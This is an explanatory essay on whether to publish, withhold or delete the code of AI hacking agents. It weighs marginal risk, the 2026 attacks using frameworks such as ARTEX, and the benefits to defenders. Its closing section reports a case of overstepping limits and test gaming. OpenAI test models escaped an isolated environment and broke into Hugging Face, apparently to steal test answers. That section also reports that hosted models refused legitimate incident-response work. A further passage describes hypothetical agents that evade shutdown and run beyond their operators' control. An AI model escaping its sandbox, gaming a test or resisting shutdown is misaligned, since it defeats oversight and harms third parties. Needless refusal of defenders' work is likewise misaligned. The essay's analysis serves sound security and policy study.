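# Releasing, withholding or deleting the code of dangerous AI agents

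## What an agent's code contains and what can be done with it

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions, using tools, to reach a goal. A chatbot asked how to find the weak points of a company's network returns text, while an agent can scan the network, read the results, try a login and continue based on what it finds. Security firms want this for penetration testing, which means attacking a client's network with permission to find weaknesses before a criminal does. Criminals want it too, and because the same software serves both, it is called dual-use. This problem is not limited to agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that tools that detect flaws in software may also help the people who exploit them.

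Developers have already put agents of this kind on the public internet. CyberStrikeAI, which connects an AI model to more than 100 security tools, has been on the code-hosting site GitHub since November 2025, according to Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*. Anyone who finds a public repository (a project's files and their history) can download it or fork it, which creates a copy under another account that can be developed separately. Developers of future agents have to decide whether to publish their code, withhold it or delete it, and much of that decision depends on what the code contains.

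### The parts of a network-testing agent

A small security firm might write an agent to test its clients' networks. The agent would use a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, to read what has happened so far and write the next step. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. The firm almost certainly would not train its own. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in 2024, in Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?*, that OpenAI's GPT-4 had reportedly cost over $100 million to train and Meta's smaller Llama 2 under $5 million. The firm would either rent a model, sending each request to a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, or run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. Renting is the norm, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng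 and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all of the 30 prominent agents it documented relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

The rest is the firm's agent code base, which calls a model but usually does not contain one. Its core is the scaffold, the ordinary software around the model (many engineers call it a "harness"). The scaffold sends the model the goal, a list of tools and a record of events so far. The model replies with an action, the scaffold runs it and adds the output to the record, and this repeats until the agent reaches the goal or a limit. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven agents, most of them built for programming. They found that the design of each agent had to address the same seven jobs, including memory, permissions and the coordination of sub-agents, even if only by leaving one out. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent,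 has roughly 100 lines of code, and its reported scores on a standard software-repair test are similar to those of systems a thousand times its size. However, the developers reported these scores themselves and used different models, and much of the extra code in the large systems handles safety, cost and recovery from errors. Still, a competent programmer could probably rebuild a working scaffold in a day.

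Prompts are the written instructions that the scaffold sends to the model, covering the agent's role, the machines it may access and the form its answers should take. An experienced tester could write a usable set quickly. Prompts may also matter less than people assume, since Barbaste and colleagues cite an experiment in which better tools and long-term memory improved a programming agent, but a better system prompt alone did not.

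Tool connections let the model start a scanner or another program with the right options and read the output. Most of these programs are already public, so the firm's contribution is the careful work of connecting them to the model. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) indicates how much this work can help. PentestGPT, an early published testing agent, completed 27% of 104 web-security exercises, and 38% when the researchers supplied missing tool documentation and usage instructions. They also examined 200 failed runs by five agents and attributed 42% of the failures to missing tools, faulty commands and similar gaps. The other 58% came from poor planning and lost information, which more tooling did not fix.

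The code also stores attack procedures for particular kinds of target, which the scaffold gives the model when they apply. These may take the most work to replace, because experts spent time developing them. One of the agents that Deng and colleagues tested, Cochise, has routines for Active Directory, the Microsoft system through which many companies manage their accounts. Cochise was mediocre on the web exercises, but on a practice company network of five machines it took over one machine with GPT-4o and two with the newer GPT-5. The other four agents took over none with GPT-4o and one each with GPT-5. These numbers are tiny, but they fit the idea that general models lack specialist knowledge. If the firm's stored procedures include a flaw that nobody has yet reported to the software's maker, that entry is the most sensitive part of the repository, because no one can look it up elsewhere.

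The last part of the code is the tests, which consist of practice machines and a scoring sheet. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) based the scoring sheet for each target on at least two independent walkthroughs and gave credit for a step only when the transcript contained direct evidence of it. An attacker can run an agent without the tests, but anyone who wants to improve an agent needs them, as does a defender who wants to know how good these agents have become.

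To misuse the agent, then, a person must hold a working model, some scaffold and a few tools. The firm's own prompts and tests are dispensable, and its stored knowledge matters mainly against harder targets. The model is the part that outsiders cannot make for themselves, and a good deal depends on whether they rent it or have the weights. Lovelace and colleagues ran an older version of PentestGPT with the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 on ordinary university hardware, with a person merely typing in the commands it proposed. No provider stood in the way, and the system completed about half the subtasks even on machines it never fully broke into. A newer, autonomous version with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 solved all three targets, but Anthropic's restrictions on high-risk security work interrupted some early trials until the team obtained approval. (Model and scaffold both changed between the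 two set-ups, so the comparison cannot tell which made the difference.)

A provider can refuse a request or close an account, but it can also miss abuse. Krebs on Security (2026) relays Amazon's account of an apparently low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 firewall devices. In practice, hardware limits who can use model weights. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mostly from well-resourced actors, because running and retraining them takes substantial computing power and skill.

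### Old code with a new model

Published code can become more capable after its release as models improve. The scaffold leaves the decisions to the model, so an upgrade can be as simple as changing the model's name in a settings file. When Deng and colleagues moved five testing agents from GPT-4o to GPT-5, all five improved on the web exercises, with PentestGPT rising from 27% to 42%. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, also reports that one scaffold's score in software repair rose from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Claude Opus 4.

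The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks how much newer models can do with a simple scaffold and a fixed limit on text per task. It measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs, then estimates the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 the institute estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded the trend. Testing an agent with today's model therefore gives only a lower bound on what the same code could do with later models.

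It is harder to say how much the scaffold itself still contributes. The five agents that Deng and colleagues compared scored between 27% and 39% with the older model and between 40% and 49% with the newer one. The researchers conclude that many clever designs were workarounds for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. By contrast, Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found that on a benchmark of general assistant tasks, the choice of scaffold changed the accuracy of a single model, Anthropic's Opus, by as much as 28 percentage points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results went against the prediction.

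The two findings are compatible. Deng and colleagues also built an agent that estimates how hard each line of attack will be before committing to it. With Claude Opus 4.5, it completed up to 91% of the web exercises, against 61% for the best older design. So a plain loop with some prompts probably adds little for anyone who has a good model, while a better planning method can add a lot, and the firm should worry about releasing the latter. Its decision should depend on the marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do. That risk depends on whether attackers have a substitute, meaning another tool or model that gives them roughly the same capability.

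### Code, weights and descriptions

Restriction works differently on each of these. Weights are expensive to produce and few organisations hold the best ones, so restricting access to them can make a difference. Once the weights are out, the developer no longer controls where the model goes or how it behaves. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists several experiments in which researchers removed a model's trained-in refusals, in one case from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for under $200 of computing. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, describe open weights as having "no undo button".

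An agent's code is small, can be copied instantly and takes much less work to write a second time. It is also hard to keep secret once the product is widely used. Anthropic has not published the source code of its programming agent, Claude Code, but Barbaste and colleagues analyzed it using a snapshot that was already circulating. Anyone who downloads an agent's code also gets any safety controls it contains, and can delete them.

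A description, such as a research paper or a blog post, explains the idea but leaves the reader to write the code, which is hard for an unskilled person but fairly easy for a professional. Sometimes people reach the same idea without a description. Lovelace and colleagues designed a memory add-on for PentestGPT, and the maintainers of PentestGPT independently documented a similar idea soon afterwards. The add-on did not help in the trials. A firm that withholds its code but publishes a detailed paper on its methods mostly delays people who could not write the code from the paper.

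### The choices

There are degrees of release, though people often argue as if there were only two options. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access to AI systems, from fully closed to fully open, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) adds that the benefits and risks depend on which components are released. For an agent's code, the options are roughly as follows, from mildest to most severe. Withholding means not publishing all or part of the code, or giving it only to chosen people, so it covers the middle three rows and the held-back portion of a partial release.

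| Choice | What happens to the code | Can the holder reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone may download, alter and pass on the whole code base | No; copies and forks survive |
| Release in part | The public gets some components, such as the scaffold and tests, and the holder keeps the rest | The holder can add more later but cannot recall what is out |
| Staged release | The holder publishes in steps, watching the effects while defenders prepare, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019 | The holder can stop before the next step; earlier steps stand |
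| Structured access | Approved people use or study the agent under the holder's conditions | Largely; the holder can end access, though not erase what users have learned or copied |
| Full withholding | Nobody outside gets the code | Yes, by publishing it |
| Takedown | A hosting site or the owner removes public copies | The site can restore them; copies elsewhere were never affected |
| Destruction | The holder erases every copy of code or weights that were never published | No, short of building them again |

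Tse and colleagues call open-weight release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The same is true of releasing code. Destruction is also one-directional, though this is mentioned less often, and the size of the loss varies enormously. Erasing a plain scaffold loses a few days' work, while erasing the weights of a leading model loses a training run that few organisations could pay for twice. Takedown is a severe measure, but it can achieve less than quiet withholding would have, because it starts after the code has been copied.

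Release and deletion are both irreversible, which favors the options between them in the table, at least while waiting does little harm. Waiting can be harmful, since defenders go without the tool in the meantime and somebody else may publish a substitute. In practice, most companies keep their agents closed. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 23 were fully closed and seven had a published framework or scaffold, among them OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Those two companies release their agents only in part, publishing the scaffold but keeping their leading models closed.

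### The case for holding back and the case for openness

Some people argue that no one should release a capability to everyone if it cannot be recalled. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open advanced models only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. They acknowledge that, as of July 2025, there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but argue that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. Tse and colleagues, who also discuss the benefits of openness at length, explain that after release a developer cannot see who is using the model, trace an abuse to its source or make anyone install a correction, so the warning level of capability has to be set lower than for a closed model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that some models might enable acute misuse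 if released with open weights, even with safeguards. Nearly all of this reasoning is about weights, and it applies to an agent's code only to the extent that the code is hard to replace.

The other camp holds that failures can be fixed only if many people are able to study them. Outsiders with full access can check a developer's claims, and some research into how models work internally is impossible without the weights. Computer security researchers have long combined openness with delay through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes after allowing time for a repair. Narayanan and Kapoor made the case for openness in a piece carried by Princeton Engineering, after a joint review found very little evidence that open language models helped bad actors more than closed models or ordinary tools did. They made an exception for image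 generators, where open models had already done distinct harm. Their security finding is from 2024 and describes far weaker models, so AISI's measurements have largely superseded it. Their point that nobody can repeat experiments on closed models after companies retire them has held up better.

### Whether to build such agents at all

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) takes a more radical view, which makes the question of release secondary. The paper ranks agents on five levels by how much control a person gives up. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model picks between branches of the program. At the third, it chooses tools and their inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes new code and runs it.

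Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, surveys and product material for the benefits and risks attributed to agents, and asked how each changes with the level of autonomy. In their view, more autonomy increases both the benefits and the risks for assistance and efficiency, and increases the risks to privacy, security and safety. Errors compound over many steps, and actions that are harmless individually can be harmful in combination. Developers who control the code an agent can use can block it from contacting outsiders, for example, but an agent that writes its own code may open a route they did not foresee. Users also come to trust a system that is usually right. The paper cites a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported over 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and the error was discovered only because people checked one warning system against another. Mitchell and colleagues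 find no clear benefit in full autonomy and would keep agents semi-autonomous, with some human control.

The paper argues from concepts and examples, and does not count accidents at each level. The missile computers were not agents, though the episode does support keeping a human check on decisions that serious. The paper considers the objection that full autonomy might be needed for artificial general intelligence and its hoped-for benefits, and replies that people should keep some control over artificial general intelligence too.

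A more awkward objection is that Mitchell and colleagues draw the line for full autonomy in two different places. Their text defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints", but their scale of levels leaves out the constraints. Under the scale, the programming agents that developers now use every day are fully autonomous, even the 100-line Mini-SWE-Agent, but many of them don't meet the definition in the text. Codex, for example, as Barbaste and colleagues describe it, checks actions against policy rules and runs them inside a sandbox, a sealed-off area of the computer. This suggests that the danger lies less in an agent writing code than in what its surroundings let the code do, which engineers can restrict without giving up the agent.

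This seems a fair answer for the imaginary firm, which runs its own agent on a client's network. It is weaker for code that the firm publishes, because whoever downloads the code then controls the sandbox and the rules.

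## What the code adds for attackers

Suppose the firm publishes its agent, and a criminal downloads it and uses it to break into a hospital. Keeping the code private might not have prevented the attack, because the criminal could have downloaded another agent, or had a coding assistant write one, and broken into the same hospital a day later. To judge the release, the firm has to compare what happens if it publishes with what happens if it doesn't, but it can observe only one of these outcomes.

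### Estimating the marginal risk

The firm has to start its estimate with a particular attacker, because the same download can be worthless to one person and decisive for another. It then identifies the best substitute that this attacker could get and operate, which may be an in-house agent for a military hacking unit or a chatbot subscription for a teenager. Finally, it can ask how much time, skill or money its code saves compared with that substitute, and whether the saving changes what the attacker does. Saving a week will probably let a military unit run the same operation a little sooner, but it creates an additional attacker when someone would otherwise have given up during that week.

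The marginal risk from each group is the number of extra attacks it would carry out with the code, multiplied by the average damage per attack. The total is the sum over all groups. Some groups can add much more than others, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 people want to break into companies but can't program. If 5% of them could build a working agent on their own and 30% could use a packaged one, publication adds 250 attackers. Ten professional gangs that already have agents add no new attackers, though they may run more attacks if the new code is faster.

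The firm should compare its agent with the other agents and models that people can get on the day of release. Most public warnings compare an attacker who has an agent with a person working by hand. That is a reasonable way to measure what AI has done to hacking in general, but it exaggerates the effect of one repository because attackers already use AI. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, says in ITPro's *‘We can assume that all threat actors are using AI’* that they all use it at least "in some capacity".

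### The case for suppression

People who want to suppress this kind of code can point to ARTEX, a framework that a developer writing in Chinese put on GitHub in August 2026 and withdrew in October. The user connects a language model from Anthropic, DeepSeek or another company, and ARTEX creates a group of agents that specialise in different parts of a break-in (Cox, 2026, *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*). In an alert on 13 November, the FBI said that the framework lets people with "minimal technical expertise" attack several targets at once (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). Some intrusions went from choosing a target to administrator-level access in under three hours.

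Packaging helps a novice because it replaces judgement as well as labor. Someone using an ordinary chatbot has to install scanners, know what to ask next and recognise when an error message means an approach has failed. ARTEX takes a goal in plain language and turns it into commands. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike told ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) that people used to have the intent to hack without the skill, but "now you only need the intent to be successful."

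The argument about scale may be even stronger. Human attackers have limited hours and spend them on valuable targets, so they often leave a supplier's forgotten web portal alone. Agents can try those targets too. The FBI said that ARTEX is good at finding partner portals, old services and other systems that get less attention from security staff, and Amazon's investigators warned that it lets small groups run several campaigns at a scale they couldn't manage before. If they are right, published agents increase the number of victims worth attacking as well as the number of attackers.

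Meyers also says these tools have found no new kinds of weakness and do what people would do, only faster and against more targets. This is good news for organisations with competent defences, but it doesn't help the many that leave known weaknesses unfixed. More unskilled attackers would reach those organisations.

The evidence for the claim about skill is weaker than the warnings suggest. Greig reports that the security firm Censys counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet, and there are probably many more behind firewalls. But a control panel can belong to a criminal, a professional tester or a curious student. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* put an earlier count at over 1,400, of which at least a tenth ran alongside other malicious tools. The purpose of the rest is unclear. Some known users are also far from novices,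 since Microsoft attributed an ARTEX attack on the software company ConnectWise to Chinese state-backed hackers.

### Whether the 2026 attacks needed published agents

A tool found on an attacker's server may have done nothing important, or it may have done important work that another tool would have done just as well. Investigators can often establish that the tool was there, and sometimes that it did important work, but they rarely try to find out whether the attack would have failed without it.

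The best documented case is the attack on more than 600 firewalls mentioned earlier. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group, got into the devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker didn't need a flaw in the firewalls, because the owners had left management pages open to the internet with weak passwords and no second login step. The attacker then entered internal networks, stole complete databases of login credentials from some victims and went after their backups, as attackers often do before using ransomware.

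The attacker relied heavily on AI, using at least two commercial models to write tools and plan attacks. They produced so much custom software that investigators would normally have suspected a well-resourced development team. But they couldn't repair a failed exploit or adapt when a network differed from the plan, and moved on to easier victims when a target had decent defences.

The link to published agent code is weaker. Team Cymru found CyberStrikeAI's banner, the text a program uses to identify itself, on a server whose address Amazon had shared, and saw traffic between that server and a FortiGate device. So the attacker apparently had the tool and may well have used it. However, AWS does not mention CyberStrikeAI, and instead describes scripts that the attacker wrote with AI help and well-known public hacking tools. The first step was password guessing, which doesn't require an agent.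 Team Cymru last saw CyberStrikeAI on the server on 30 January, nearly three weeks before the campaign ended, though its scans could have missed the tool after that. The commercial models clearly mattered to the attacker, but it is unclear whether CyberStrikeAI helped.

(The attacker's plans also cited academic research on offensive AI agents. A developer who withholds code and publishes the paper should keep this in mind, although nobody knows how much the papers helped.)

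Team Cymru saw 21 servers running CyberStrikeAI between 20 January and 26 February, many of them in China, Singapore and Hong Kong, and took this as a sharp increase in operational use. But a server running the tool is not evidence of an attack. The security company Kaspersky provided better evidence in November, when it described a campaign against educational organisations in Africa and Latin America. According to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026), the attackers used CyberStrikeAI after getting into the network, and went from exploring it to controlling all of it. The tool was useful to the attackers in this campaign, though several other frameworks offer similar functions and might have served as well.

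Google and its incident-response unit, Mandiant, had by then seen enough of these intrusions to publish *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), a guide to defending against what they call agentic offensive frameworks. On 16 November, Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026) reported that Google had seen two open-source frameworks, CAIRN and PentAGI, used against an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia. This shows that real attackers use published agents, but it doesn't show what the agents contributed.

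However, capable groups evidently don't have to wait for someone to publish an agent. The second report describes a system that Google's analysts named exploit_agent, which they believe ran the first attack with no human involved at any stage. It studies the repairs that software makers publish, infers which flaw each repair fixes, then writes and launches an attack. Its targets included French media and education websites. Otto does not describe it as a public framework, and the code contained comments in Russian, so the attackers probably built it themselves or had a model build it. Google also found a group linked to China developing its own attack framework.

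Google's figures on speed are harder to interpret. Google counted 22 flaws in August that attackers exploited before the software's maker knew of them, compared with a monthly average of 11 earlier in 2026 and eight in 2025. AI may well explain part of the increase, but ARTEX can't explain much of it because ARTEX only came out that month. Many exploits that are produced quickly also fail. After the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used on many websites, repaired two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most didn't work.

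The official Swiss account changed within days. On 24 November, *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, by the Swiss National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), announced the country's first confirmed cases, which affected operators of critical infrastructure in at least two sectors. The NCSC said that every attack it knew of had succeeded. Two days later its head, Florian Schütz, put the total at five attacks, four of them successful. EconoTimes' *Switzerland Confirms Five AI-Agent Attacks, Four Successful Breaches* (2026) adds that three of the attacks targeted infrastructure operators, two of them successfully, and that none of the five caused significant disruption. The attacks' success rate can't be calculated from these figures, because an organisation is much more likely to notice and report a breach than a failed attempt.

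The Swiss cases show that agents took part, but not that a person with ordinary tools would have failed. The headline of *Swiss cyber chief* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the agency's view that agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw. The agency now wants organisations to install critical repairs within 24 hours, which suggests that its main worry is time. An agent may not be able to get into any system that a skilled attacker couldn't, but it can try to exploit a flaw before the owner has repaired it.

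The Italian warning, from the same week, deals more directly with skill. As The Hacker News quotes it, the national response team CSIRT Italia said that agents had found configuration mistakes, combined minor flaws into serious attacks and rewritten malicious code during an attack to avoid detection. It concluded that even attackers "with little structure" could now reach a level that normally depends on the skill of human operators. For a decision about publishing, the warning again uses the wrong baseline. The team compared agents with traditional hacking, but the firm needs to know how its agent compares with the other AI tools that the same attackers could use. The Hacker News' list of the tools in the two agencies' warnings includes DeepSeek Harness, which the AI company DeepSeek hosts on its own GitHub account.

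An experiment could answer the question better than more investigations could. Researchers could give novices a practice network and the same model, then give half of them a packaged hacking agent and the rest a general programming agent. The difference between the two groups' results would measure fairly directly what the packaging adds. The agent comparisons in the previous section usefully hold the task fixed while varying the agent or the model, but they don't involve novices.

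### Agents that run whole campaigns

Somebody still has to choose ARTEX's objectives, supply it with a model and keep its servers running. In March 2026, policy researchers described a future system, the highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA), that would need none of this help. By their definition, a HACCA can start and sustain an entire campaign against well-defended networks without human supervision. It must be able to do at least roughly what ten experienced hackers could do in several months with up to $1 million, the level of criminal groups such as Conti and REvil.

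Such an agent needs to be good at breaking in, staying hidden and keeping itself running. The researchers divide the last of these into five tactics: setting up and running its own servers, coordinating many copies of itself, acquiring money and computing power, evading detection and shutdown, and adapting or improving itself as defences change. An agent that could do all this could continue after its operators lost control of it, so the researchers treat it as a possible attacker in its own right as well as a tool.

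Published frameworks already cover some of the list. ARTEX coordinates several agents, and Amazon found a crude kind of self-funding among ARTEX users. Greig reports that groups with links to China used ARTEX to steal access keys for commercial AI models, then used the stolen access to search for more keys. Stealth seems much further off. The FBI noted that ARTEX sets off defenders' alarms because it makes so many attempts, although it moves too fast for many defenders to keep up.

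The researchers expect states to have HACCAs first, because development takes money and expertise, followed closely by state contractors. Criminals would follow as costs fall and the components become standard products. A mid-level criminal gang might then have skills that only the elite hacking unit of America's National Security Agency once had. Attackers could also get agents from security companies. Criminals and state hackers have repeatedly abused Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for authorised security testing, and an advanced testing agent could leak in the same way.

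ARTEX started as a public project in August, and by October Microsoft had reported that state-backed hackers were using it. It did not follow the expected order, in which such tools spread from states to criminals. That order probably fits expensive models and secret government systems better than a small code base, which becomes available to everyone at once.

The researchers' suggested date for HACCAs, 2028 to 2030, also looks late. They warned that it depends on existing trends continuing and on test tasks resembling real operations. They used estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles every seven months in software engineering and every eight in cyber work. AISI has since measured much faster doubling in cyber work, so the same extrapolation would now give an earlier date. That extrapolation still wouldn't show whether success on practice tasks carries over to months of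 work against defenders who fight back.

If the firm's code coordinates agents well, the firm should estimate what the code could do with later models before deciding today whether to release it, and should also account for the substitutes that will exist by then.

### Whether substitutes are good enough

Many security experts reply that attackers can already get all this elsewhere. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) gives an example investigated by OALABS Research, in which one hacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. He carelessly edited his CV on a computer he was using for the attacks, and many of his instructions were vague. The models filled in the rest, from researching targets to writing exploits. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one policy violation and Opus 4.5 flagged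 nine. Uren doesn't mention a packaged hacking framework, and general-purpose models seem to have been an adequate substitute for this hacker.

Uren argues that the same hacker could now get similar help from an open-weight model such as Qwen 3.6 on his own computer, and that trying to keep dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle". Measurements give this some support. The AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). An attacker who can't use a leading closed model must therefore wait about half a year for a comparable one that no provider can switch off.

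Such averages can hide differences between tasks. Kimi K2.5 came out about two months after Opus 4.5 and six weeks after GPT-5.2. An independent evaluation that Uren cites found it competitive with both on structured security tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting flaws. So open-weight models may catch up quickly on routine work but take longer on the hardest parts. In June, Uren thought open-weight models sped up experts but could not yet run fully automated campaigns on request.

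The lag between open-weight and closed models only partly determines how much the code would help attackers. If the firm's agent is strong because it calls a leading closed model, an attacker with any decent scaffold can catch up when the open-weight models do. But if it is strong because of its planning method, like the agent that Deng and colleagues built, someone would still have to reinvent that method or copy it from a paper, even with a better open-weight model.

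Money is probably not much of an obstacle. The FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common choice on the ARTEX systems it linked to attackers, partly because they are cheap and partly because they showed no obvious guardrails when users presented the work as penetration testing. Groups that ran ARTEX on stolen keys paid almost nothing for the model. A cost per success, which includes failed attempts, would be more useful to the firm than a cost per run. A hypothetical agent that costs $5 a run and succeeds once in 200 runs would cost $1,000 per success, which is also the most that a scale from the think tank RAND allows for an amateur's attack. Cheap models let attackers afford many failed attempts, which favors those who don't care which victim they get.

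Rebuilding the software has become easy too. CyberInsider reports on an intrusion from the second quarter of 2026 in which an attacker used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions to build and launch a credential-theft operation in less than six hours. Withholding a scaffold would delay such an attacker by only a few hours. But the instructions had already been written, by someone who knew what to put in them. The FortiGate attacker also had AI-written tools, which AWS found tended to fail in unusual conditions. A homemade agent can substitute for software that an expert has tested and maintained, but it is often worse.

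### Why unskilled attackers gain more than states

A state can usually make the substitute itself. In September 2025, two months before CyberStrikeAI appeared on GitHub and almost a year before ARTEX, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, probably sponsored by China, in which AI agents carried out 80–90% of the tactical work against about 30 targets. State hackers do use published code, as they did in the ConnectWise attack. They may like it because it is free and because a widely used tool gives investigators fewer clues about who is using it. Without ARTEX, they would probably have lost little more than some engineering time.

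A substitute helps an unskilled person only if they can find it, install it and tell when it has gone wrong, so even small obstacles matter. The original ARTEX has a Chinese interface, and Meyers suggested to ABC News that anyone who spoke Mandarin could use it. Other developers have since published versions in more languages, according to Microsoft. Those versions would matter little to a state unit, but they could make the tool usable for many would-be criminals.

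The hacker in the OALABS case is the best counterexample, since he had little skill and managed with commercial models. But he worked through more than 1,000 sessions, which suggests more patience than most people with a passing interest in crime have. He also depended on companies that could have closed his accounts or kept records for the police. An attacker who runs a packaged agent on a local model doesn't depend on those companies.

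The table gives a rough estimate for a new agent that is about as good as those already in circulation, as of December 2026.

| Attacker | Best substitute | What the new agent would save |
|---|---|---|
| State hacking unit | An agent of its own | A few days of engineering |
| Skilled criminal group | A public framework, or a custom agent built in hours | Little, unless the code holds a better method or an unreported flaw |
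| Patient person with some technical ability | A commercial or open-weight coding assistant | Trial and error, and knowing what to try next |
| Novice | A copy of ARTEX or a similar package | Little if that package works for them; a great deal if the new one is the first that does |

The last row depends on what other developers have already released. The first agent that a complete novice can operate may create thousands of attackers, while the tenth creates few because novices already have the other nine. An ordinary testing agent published now is probably closer to the tenth. Every developer after the first can use this reasoning as an excuse, but it fails for agents that are easier to use or clearly more capable than the rest, which are also the qualities that legitimate users want most.

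## What open access gives defenders and safety researchers

Before publishing its agent, the firm should also ask how people other than criminals would use it. Advocates of openness mention four benefits, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

- Other people can reproduce a result. The best evidence would be a team that confirmed or overturned a finding by running the published code, and that couldn't easily have done so from a written description.
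- Outsiders can find failure modes, the particular ways in which an agent goes wrong. New failures count as evidence if people without the code would probably have missed them.
- Defenders can build detection rules and other protections. A rule derived from the code should catch real attacks, and should come earlier than one that someone could have written from a previous victim's logs.
- People can work without the developer's permission. This matters when a developer refuses to allow something that turns out to be useful.

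Successes that depended on open model weights are poor evidence for publishing a hacking agent's code. This includes the most striking case of 2026.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Between 9 and 13 July 2026 an AI agent attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets, and got into its internal systems. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that it never meant to release. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' refusals and was testing their hacking ability on ExploitGym, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software they used to install packages and exploited it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test.

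Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort through alerts, detected the intrusion. Staff first sent the records to leading commercial models to work out what the agent had touched, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Such records are full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

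The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Analysis agents built on GLM-5.2 went through more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstructed the order of the attack, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. According to the later technical timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes, open-weight models, mainly GLM-5.2, also deciphered most of the material the agent had encrypted. The only customer content the agent had opened was five datasets that seemed connected with the test.

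Running the model locally also kept the working credentials in the records on site. Hosted access may expose a user's prompts and outputs to the provider, which Commey (2026) lists among its general drawbacks in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*

The case shows that a defender in an emergency can need a capable model that no provider can switch off, and that an open-weight model was good enough here. It can't show how much the model helped Hugging Face, because nobody gave the same records to a hosted model whose provider had approved the work, or to an experienced team working by hand. The comparison between hours and days is the company's own estimate, and the disclosure gives no count of the events that GLM-5.2 misread. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in its conclusion because its business depends on open models, although OpenAI contributed to the later timeline and has not disputed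 the refusals.

Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), published four days later, is a practical guide to doing this. Many organisations would find it hard. One reader of the disclosure asked what a victim without a large server should do, and another replied that four Spark desktop AI computers would run GLM-5.2. Even if that is right, somebody has to buy the machines in advance and know how to use them during an attack.

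Prior approval from a provider might have solved the refusal problem more easily, but OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for security work only after the attack. Even with approval, Hugging Face would have had to send its records outside the company and rely on a provider that could turn out to be involved. Forlini, citing Reuters, reports that over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, after Hugging Face had gone public, OpenAI employees began to see signs that the agent had escaped. OpenAI says its security team discovered the unusual activity internally, but doesn't say when. Whenever that was, Hugging Face could investigate and publish without waiting for OpenAI.

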